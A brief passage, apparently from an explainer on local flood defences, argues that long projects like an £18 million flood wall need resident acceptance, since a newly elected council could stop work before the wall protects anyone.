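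Slow projects depend on acceptance even more, because a flood wall may take longer to build than a council's term of office. If residents never accepted the plan, they may elect a new council that stops the work after the town has spent most of its £18 million but before the wall protects anyone.
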